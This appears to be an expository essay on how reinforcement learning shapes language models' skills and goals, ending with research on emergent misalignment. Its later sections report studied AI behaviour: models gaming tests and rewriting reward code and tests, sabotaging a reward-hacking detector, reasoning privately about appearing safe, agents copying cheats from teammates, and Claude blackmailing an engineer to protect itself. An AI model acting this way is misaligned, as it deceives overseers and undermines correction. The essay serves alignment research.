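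These estimates are based on different conditions, but most of the gap between them is real disagreement. Belrose and Pope's figure is hard to justify by refuting counting arguments alone, because graders might reward deception directly, as Cotra feared. Carlsmith's figure is also a personal judgement, and he called the looser counting argument in his report "not especially principled".

### Is reinforcement learning itself to blame?

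In 2024 contributors to an online discussion considered whether a system trained with less reinforcement learning (RL) would be safer than an equally capable one trained with more. One answered that the term "RL" covers too much to be a useful measure of risk, since an engineer could even design RL that makes the same updates as learning from examples. On this view, the risk depends on how much freedom the training leaves the system.

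The contributor imagined training a two-legged robot in a simulator. If each step earns or loses reward, the robot will probably learn something like walking. If it earns reward only when it climbs a mountain 15 kilometres away, it could learn almost any way of getting there, including exploiting the simulator's physics to fly. But a robot that starts with random movements would never earn that reward, so in practice RL with such distant rewards needs a good starting model or a carefully structured environment.

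Another contributor thought that much could still go wrong between these extremes. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, has enough structure to train successfully, yet it plays moves that nobody could predict from its code. The same contributor warned that new concerns would arise if RL came to play a massively larger role in language models, as it since has. Ngo and colleagues also cite tests in which language models trained with more RL expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, although a model's answers are weak evidence of what it would do.

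Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, once believed that AI systems were more dangerous the more RL was used to train them, but later retracted this. Gillen had confused being goal-directed with being dangerous, and was also wrong to think that RL makes goal-directedness more likely at a given level of capability. A system that can complete a difficult month-long project must be able to keep working towards a goal, whether it learned this from reward or by imitating people.

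In the discussion that followed, one participant objected that high capability requires only the ability to pursue whatever goal the context supplies. The reply was that changeable goals are unstable. Someone who chases ice cream whenever they see it will be worse at everything else and will try to break the habit. A system that does long research projects might likewise have reason to remove conflicts among its goals. Others doubted that such a system would end up trying to reshape the world around a single aim, because it can be very good at research without doing so.

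Gillen's correction applies to systems of equal capability, but developers add RL because they expect it to make models more capable. Models trained with more RL could therefore still be more dangerous, even if RL is no worse than other ways of reaching the same capability. The strength of that correlation depends on how much general skill a model gains from practising maths and code.

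## 2024 to 2026: training language models on maths and code, and how far the skill carries over

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained with RL to reason through difficult problems. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training makes the chains that lead to correct answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025 and published much of its method. Researchers elsewhere could then try RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on models whose weights anyone can download. Their experiments mainly test the first of the four links, that skill on narrow tasks becomes general skill.

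The grader in RLVR can be very simple. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system, uses a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference and −1 if it doesn't. The usual alternative is a learned model of what people like, which is prone to reward hacking. Checking the answer avoids that problem, but it gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

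### Starting from a pretrained model

AlphaZero began with random play, but language models go through at least one stage of training before RL. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text. Developers then usually train it on worked examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

RL alone would not work on an untrained language model, because it can only strengthen answers that earn a reward. GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 tokens, so a network that picked them at random would produce any particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts. Random play in chess, by contrast, produces some wins. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how good the starting model has to be in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

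The training seems to require a model that already has the basic skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion weights needed a trillion tokens of pretraining before they began to make the simplest two-step inferences without written reasoning, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's birthplace. When pretraining had left basic skills weak, further training could supply them only if it lasted about as long as pretraining.

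Game-playing agents are limited evidence about language models. A pretrained language model has processed many descriptions of computers, electricity and people before RL begins, so it is less open to the objection critics raised against Omohundro's chess robot, that a chess program can't represent being unplugged. RL on maths problems also changes weights that the model uses for everything else, whereas OpenAI Five had no abilities outside Dota 2 for training to affect.

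### One update from eight attempts

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely adopted method that gets its baseline from several attempts at the same problem. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the central formula, which assigns attempt i an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ.

- r_i is the reward for attempt i.
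- μ is the average reward in the group.
- σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The average is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.732, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.577. The training program makes the tokens in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The positive and negative advantages each total about 3.46 in size, so they cancel. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

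On hard tasks, the model learns nothing from many groups of attempts because every attempt in the group gets the same reward. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that this happens to 43 per cent of groups of eight when the model succeeds in one attempt in ten, and to 66 per cent when it succeeds in one in twenty.

Comparing attempts can also reduce invalid steps. Suppose one of the two successes and five of the six failures contain the same invalid shortcut. The advantages of those six attempts add up to 1.732 − 5 × 0.577 = −1.15, so training makes the shortcut less likely. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the one with the shortcut. When Abdulsalam and colleagues compared the methods, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but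 then levelled off, and its models kept making many more invalid steps. However, GRPO would strengthen a shortcut that usually earns the reward, even if the designers didn't want the model to use it.

### Does RL add ability or draw out what is there?

Researchers often test whether RL adds ability by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would have a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. A high pass@256 with a low pass@1 means the model can find the solution but rarely does.

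Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on maths, code and picture-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model (one with only pretraining) with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

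An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has quadrupled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve B. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this in one of their own runs, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

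A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school maths questions. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one attempt had reasoned correctly. The pattern was the same for code, which is harder to guess because a program has to pass every test. Making the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap. But their models were fairly small, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result.

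*ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and co-authors, tried longer training later in 2025. Many training programs penalise a model for moving away from a fixed earlier copy of itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, this penalty eventually outweighs the reward, so ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps. ProRL avoids the stall by regularly replacing the old copy with a recent one. The paper reported that long training let models solve some problems that the base model had failed even with many attempts. The clearest gains were on puzzles in which letters form two-dimensional patterns.

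### Problems the starting model never solved

Later experiments used problems that pretraining could hardly have covered. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2010 game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, with a newly invented programming language and new puzzles, such as accepting only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each puzzle.

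Ordinary GRPO achieved nothing there because every attempt earned a reward of 0. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1 per cent, but training now had occasional successes to reinforce. They then switched to a strict pass-or-fail reward. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. The same recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles.

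This is good evidence that RL can teach a model to do something it practically couldn't do before. It also shows that skill can jump within a single training run, though only on one kind of puzzle. An engineer tracking only the rate of complete solutions would have had almost no warning.

To study where a new method comes from, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then used RL to train it on problems too long to solve that way within the space allowed. Before RL, the network solved no problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve some within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a". These combined steps overtook single-rule steps about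 12,500 iterations into training.

RL produced few combined steps in the network unless pretraining had included runs of consecutive simplifying moves. The same number of simplifying moves scattered through pretraining did not work. The length limit also made the problems hard by ruling out the obvious solution. The researchers found a similar result in a language model with 4 billion weights that simplified logic circuits. After RL, it solved 27 of 40 problems just beyond the limit, but only 4 of 40 at the hardest level. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used one simplification that training had neither shown it nor required.

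Shen and colleagues used chess to measure how pretraining and RL combine. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and applied RL on puzzles with one correct solution. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. The models also learned to consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still struggled to find lines of more than five moves.

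Models that performed better after pretraining also performed better after RL. The correlation between pretraining error and performance on chess puzzles after RL was between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value, depending on the amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The researchers found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights trained on maths, so it doesn't seem limited to chess.

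*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then used RL to consolidate what the model had learned. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose in three model families. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

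So Yue and colleagues were right about ordinary RLVR in 2025, but not about RL in general. RL can build new procedures if the model has the component skills and the reward gives it a way to start learning them. Even if RL only drew out existing ability, that would not be very reassuring. A skill that appears in one attempt in a thousand is of little use to an agent, which often can't tell which attempt was right or undo the others. RL that made such a skill reliable would also let the agent finish much longer jobs.

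### How much more RL would cost

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that gains from RL would soon become too expensive. Developers can use more computing power for RL before they release a model, or for inference, by letting the model write more reasoning for each answer. Ord compared the two using OpenAI's published charts of scores on AIME, a difficult school maths competition.

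| What OpenAI increased | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL training, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| RL training, o1 and its successor o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes 100 times more inference, at 30 points per tenfold increase, and about 10,000 times more RL, at about 15 points per tenfold increase. At these rates, 10 times more RL raises the score only as much as about 3 times more inference. This matches the comparison between o1 and o3, where o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

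Increasing RL was cheap at first because developers had done so little of it. If RL adds 1 per cent to the cost of pretraining, doing 10 times as much raises the total cost by about 9 per cent. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, doing 10 times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that the cost of RL for its model Grok 4 had reached that of pretraining in July 2025. Ord thought that other developers were not far behind, and expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning before cheap progress from RL ended.

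Ord estimates that RL compute would need to grow a million times to match one step between GPT generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which earlier research, some of it on board games, suggested was worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord takes RL to need twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so three tenfold increases become six, which makes a million. The estimate is very sensitive to this ratio. If it were one and a half instead of two, the answer would be about 32,000. The RL charts also come from one company and one kind of exam.

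Researchers have since fitted curves to RL runs. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier result by Khatri and co-authors, who found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as RL computing power grows and eventually approaches a ceiling. In the middle of the curve, performance is roughly

R(C) = R_ref + B × log10(C / C_ref).

C is the computing power spent on RL, C_ref is a reference amount, and R_ref is the performance at that amount. B is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, which was about 16 points for OpenAI's models on AIME. This fits Ord's claim that each equal gain takes ten times as much computing power as the last. However, in Shen and colleagues' experiments B was larger for models with more pretraining, so a value measured on o1 may not hold for a later model. They also found that the best share of computing power to give RL rose as the total grew, from 5 to 32 per cent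 for their model with 20 million weights.

### One bit per episode

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Ord also argued that RL gives a model very little to learn from. He measured this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Late in pretraining, each token of text provides about 3 bits that the model could not have predicted. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1 bit, however long the episode. If the model passes only 10 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.47 bits, because the frequent failures are expected and so provide little information.

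With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per episode, RL provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. An agent might write a million tokens to complete a task that takes a person an hour or two, which raises the ratio to 3 million. Ord therefore predicted that RL would give models deep skill in whatever developers trained them on, without the breadth that pretraining gave them. DeepMind's Atari and Go agents had been skilled but narrow in this way. If the prediction held, new models would surprise people less often with abilities that nobody had trained.

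Ord pointed out several weaknesses in this argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are much more useful than others. Graders can also award partial credit. A task with 12 separate checks then has 13 possible scores, which could provide up to 3.7 bits.

The usefulness of each bit may matter most. An instruction such as "check every requirement before you stop" takes few bits to specify, but following it would help on almost any long task. RL could therefore have broad effects by teaching only a few habits like this one.

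### Practice on 1,700 coding tasks

In 2026, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI tested how far such training carries over. They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model with a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and trained it using RL alone, in one pass through 1,700 tasks that Surge had experts build. In 1,000 of these, the model had to change an existing program, and hidden tests checked both the new features and the old ones. In the other 700, it had to produce some other result from a computer's command line.

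The reward was the share of requested checks that the model passed, so passing 3 out of 12 gave a reward of 0.25. If the model broke any existing feature that the tests covered, the reward was zero, even if it passed all 12 requested checks. The researchers trained a small add-on instead of adjusting all the weights. Earlier work had found that this is enough for RL, because each episode carries so little information.

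They then tested the model on six outside benchmarks, none of which shared any tasks with the training set:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 |
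| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |

SWE-Marathon tasks involve building whole systems, which can take an agent hours, and the training set contained nothing comparable. In two of the benchmarks, the model also ran inside agent software it had not used in training.

The original model had often come close to succeeding. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86 per cent of the tests for the new feature. In one case it met almost all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, which made 16 of 137 tests fail. The trained model put them where the instructions said. On another task, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files but had no sample files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor to make some. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than facts about programming.

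That conclusion is plausible, but it comes from reading attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved, where its habits would look good. The researchers did one training run, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon came from solving five tasks instead of one. Their employer also has an interest in showing that its tasks work. The gains are still hard to dismiss, since they appeared on all six benchmarks and were statistically significant when pooled.

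These results make Ord's forecast look too pessimistic about what a modest amount of RL can do. The whole run used about 14,000 attempts and 64 processors, and it improved a model that was already good at coding. The gains didn't depend on taking more steps, as the median number on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. The results don't refute Ord's claim about scaling, because nobody has shown what 10 or 100 times more of this training would add. Frontier models kept improving in 2026, but developers rarely publish how much computing power they use for RL.

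### From office work to code

All of those benchmarks involved software, so the transfer was between related tasks. An earlier study from the same company tested transfer between less similar tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web browsers, but no software engineering. A typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

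The model's score on similar held-out office tasks rose from 10.0 to 27.5 per cent. It also gained 3.5 to 9.6 points on three outside tests of tool use. On SWE-Bench Pro it went from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent, and on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench from 44.9 to 47.7. The share of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent, although no office task had asked it to test code. The model seems to have learned to check its work on the office tasks and carried that habit over to software.

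Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gain. The original model almost never solved the tasks, so the researchers first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model. They didn't measure the effects of the two stages separately. Their reward also gave some credit for effort, such as using several tools and finishing normally, so part of the gain could come from the model trying harder. An earlier reward graded parts of each attempt along the way, and the model learned to score well on those parts instead of completing the task.

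The kind of skill that transferred matters more to the question of general agency than the size of the gains. Pursuing a goal over many steps involves keeping the original aim in view while fixing a problem along the way, and checking the result before stopping. These skills would help with almost any goal. But people supplied the goal in all of these tests, so the results are evidence of greater competence and don't show that the model had acquired a goal of its own.

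### Maths and conversation

People also want models to do tasks that don't have checkable answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a base model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the type of grader. For conversation, the grader was a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer without being given a correct answer.

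| Training | MATH500 (maths) | AIME (harder maths) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Mixed subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths did, but the model trained on maths was far worse at conversation than the one trained on conversation. A second model, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many prompts with checked answers, did no better at conversation, so too little data probably doesn't explain the gap.

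Much of the gain in maths probably came from drawing out ability the base model already had, since such different training produced nearly the same gain. Yin and colleagues found that the models made fewer reasoning errors, not just fewer mistakes in presenting answers. The gap in conversation is partly expected, because AlpacaEval uses another model to judge which answer is better, and training with a reward model optimises for something very similar. A checker that looks only at the final answer doesn't reward clarity or helpfulness along the way.

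### Where transfer fails

Training on maths did not raise scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on mixed subjects lowered the score by 4.5 points, even though most of the training questions came from science and related fields. Better reasoning apparently doesn't make up for missing knowledge, and RL can make a model slightly worse at tasks close to those it was trained on.

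Sun and colleagues tested how well a model's skill carries over to problems increasingly unlike those it trained on. They used RL to train a model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. It then solved 70 to 85 per cent of new problems at the difficulty it had trained on, 50 to 75 per cent at the next level, 15 to 50 per cent at the one after that, and under 10 per cent at the hardest. When problems required it to combine skills it had learned separately, such as handling gravity and a moving box, it solved 60 to 70 per cent. But its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of idea, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

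Similar difficulty did not guarantee transfer either. In the robot-sorting game, practice on puzzles about recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involved patterns, but practice on equally hard puzzles that treated the colours as numbers did not.

Repeating the same tasks can also make a model worse. When researchers at Surge AI trained their office model on the same 363 tasks a second and third time, its answers became less varied and its performance fell. They suspected that new tasks would help more than repetition, as DeepMind had found in XLand. Developers who follow that advice will train models on more and more kinds of task, and the models will get the most practice at whatever habits those tasks have in common, including bad ones.

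## 2024 to 2026: whether bad habits learned on narrow tasks spread

A model that learned to check its work on office tasks also began testing its code more often. Bad habits might carry over in the same way. Reward hacking is the obvious concern, because RL reinforces any cheating that a flawed grader rewards. A model that games one kind of test might only learn to game similar tests, or it might become less honest in general. Since 2024, researchers have investigated this by training models on one narrow kind of misbehaviour and looking for others. Their results mainly concern the third of the four links, whether a system's goals conflict with what people want.

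### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, asked whether mild gaming of rewards could lead to reward tampering, or interfering with the process that computes the reward. They trained a language model on a series of tasks, each rewarding slightly worse behaviour than the one before. In an early task, the model earned reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could edit a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The last task, which they reserved for testing, gave the model access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward.

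After training on the series, the model rewrote that code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without this training never tampered with the code in 100,000 attempts. At the trained model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times. Retraining the model not to flatter users made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

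The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the rate is very low. But the researchers designed a graded series of tasks, each with an easy way to cheat. Their experiment shows that gaming can spread to more serious misbehavior, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would cause this.

### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors found that narrower training had a much broader effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies a program with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o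 gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, about 6 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

The effect, which researchers now call emergent misalignment, depended on the context of the request as well as the code. When the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but stayed well behaved elsewhere. Training on secure code had no bad effect either.

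Betley and co-authors used supervised fine-tuning, not RL, so their model imitated bad examples that people had chosen. Researchers at OpenAI later produced emergent misalignment with RL too, but only by deliberately rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. The effect also does not look like scheming, because a system with a secret plan would have no reason to answer a casual question by saying that it wanted to enslave humanity.

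### A change of character

The leading explanation is that narrow training changes a model's picture of what kind of agent it is. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by and about many kinds of people, fictional characters and robots. Later training gets it to answer mostly as one character, a helpful assistant. Someone who hides security holes from customers is probably dishonest about other things, so training a model to hide them could make it more likely to play a dishonest character in general.

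Suppose a model is 9,999 times as likely to play an honest programmer as a dishonest one. The honest programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in 1 per cent of programs, and the dishonest one does so in 90 per cent. Each training example with an unmentioned hole then multiplies the odds of the dishonest character by 90. After two examples its probability is 45 per cent, and after three it is nearly 99 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would write it equally often, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent doesn't perform this exact calculation, but the calculation shows how training on a few narrow examples could have broad effects, and why the reason given for the behaviour matters.

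Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, review evidence from models' internal activity. One group found patterns that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns made a model misbehave on many kinds of task. Another found that training on bad advice suppresses patterns linked to explaining and advising, and that reactivating them restores good behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to cheat but contained no examples of cheating. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, but the character account would predict them, because the documents changed only what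 the models had read about themselves.

### Cheating in realistic coding tasks

The most relevant experiment for this debate appears in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic published in November 2025. They trained a pretrained model further on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. They then applied RL in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew a model could exploit. One trick was to exit the program with a success signal before any test had run.

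The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that no grader had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included private reasoning about how to look safe while pursuing other goals. After ordinary safety training, which consisted of conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools.

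The researchers got better results by preventing the cheating itself, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during RL that cheating was allowed. The last method, called inoculation prompting, needed only one extra line of instructions. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This resembles the result with the security class. Exploiting a test on request isn't dishonest, so training a model to do it is unlikely to give the model a dishonest character. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a separate study in which models told to misbehave during training were also less likely to misbehave later without that instruction.

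MacDiarmid and co-authors made cheating far easier to learn than a careful developer would, since they picked exploitable environments and supplied a description of the tricks. Attempts to reproduce the result elsewhere have found less severe misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an attempt by Sid Black and co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), who trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights on programming-contest problems. The models reliably learned to cheat, but they didn't show the strong and consistent misbehaviour that MacDiarmid's team had found at Anthropic. The essay's own experiment used RL alone and produced cheating without serious misalignment.

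Cheating on tests therefore doesn't always make a model worse in other ways. Perhaps smaller models associate cheating less strongly with other bad conduct, or the documents about cheating contributed to Anthropic's result. Either explanation would fit the character account, in which the outcome depends on what a model already associates with cheating. This makes the next model's behavior harder to forecast, because a developer can't infer those associations from the reward alone.

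### Cheats that agents copy from each other

Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent had to fail that test or report it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Over 17 experiments, Vaid ran 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. About four fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

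Only 7 per cent of the agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

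Vaid considers two explanations: agents may treat the record as permission to cheat, or they may simply learn a working method from it. Permission clearly has some effect, because agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and had not read this. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which fits the second explanation better.

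Vaid also tested whether the habit lasts. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the difference disappeared. All the problems were of the same type, with one faulty test, so these results don't show whether the habit spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour.

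In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Within a few rounds, 30 per cent of the others were cheating on the first problem. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of agents cheating to 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

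Since the models' weights never changed, these experiments show how strongly a situation can affect what a model does, but not that the model acquired a lasting disposition. Vaid leaves open the possibility that such a disposition could form if developers trained later models on work that contained accepted cheats. Permission made Vaid's agents cheat more, while in MacDiarmid's experiment at Anthropic it limited what else the model learned from cheating. Developers who use inoculation prompting accept the cheating to avoid worse behavior.

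### Rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training a model to behave well in narrow settings improves its behaviour in general, as narrow bad behaviour may worsen it. They generated realistic conversations that each called for one of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm, in 12 fields including law, health and engineering. They replaced 5 per cent of an ordinary RL mix with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the trait. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the ordinary mix alone.

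The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of honesty, safety and helpfulness in health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

A stricter version used only conversations about health, and that model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Nobody had rewarded it for honest coding in the added conversations, so this is nearly the reverse of Betley's result, in which training on code affected answers on other subjects.

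Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked some less interesting explanations:

- The conversations might have helped whatever the reward was. But when the researchers rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding beneficial traits improved seven of them.
- The model might just have refused more often. Refusals on the alignment tests did rise, from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent, and in everyday conversation from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But on questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.
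- It might have recognised that it was being tested. On 16 tests that used material from real users, it did better on 14, although the average gain was only 3.6 points.

The researchers also tested whether the good behaviour would last by fine-tuning the improved model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the same fine-tuning lowered the score of a model from before RL by 0.36. This may mean that good behaviour learned through RL is hard to undo. But the second model had received no RL at all, so ordinary RL might offer similar protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

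The improved model also scored 30.5 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, against 23.4 per cent for the comparison model, but the reason is unclear. Careful habits may help with code, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. The study's error bars cover only variation among test answers, so they can't rule out the second explanation. OpenAI's data also give only modest support to the idea of a single underlying good character. Across the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of alignment tests was about 0.1, so a model that did well on one test was only slightly more likely to do well on another.

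A December 2026 replication succeeded on one open model, but the effect was weaker on others. Emergent misalignment has varied similarly between models.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's attempts to correct its own models show in more detail which lessons carry over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in which Claude, acting as an agent in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to protect itself or its assigned goal. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it still did any of these things.

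| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
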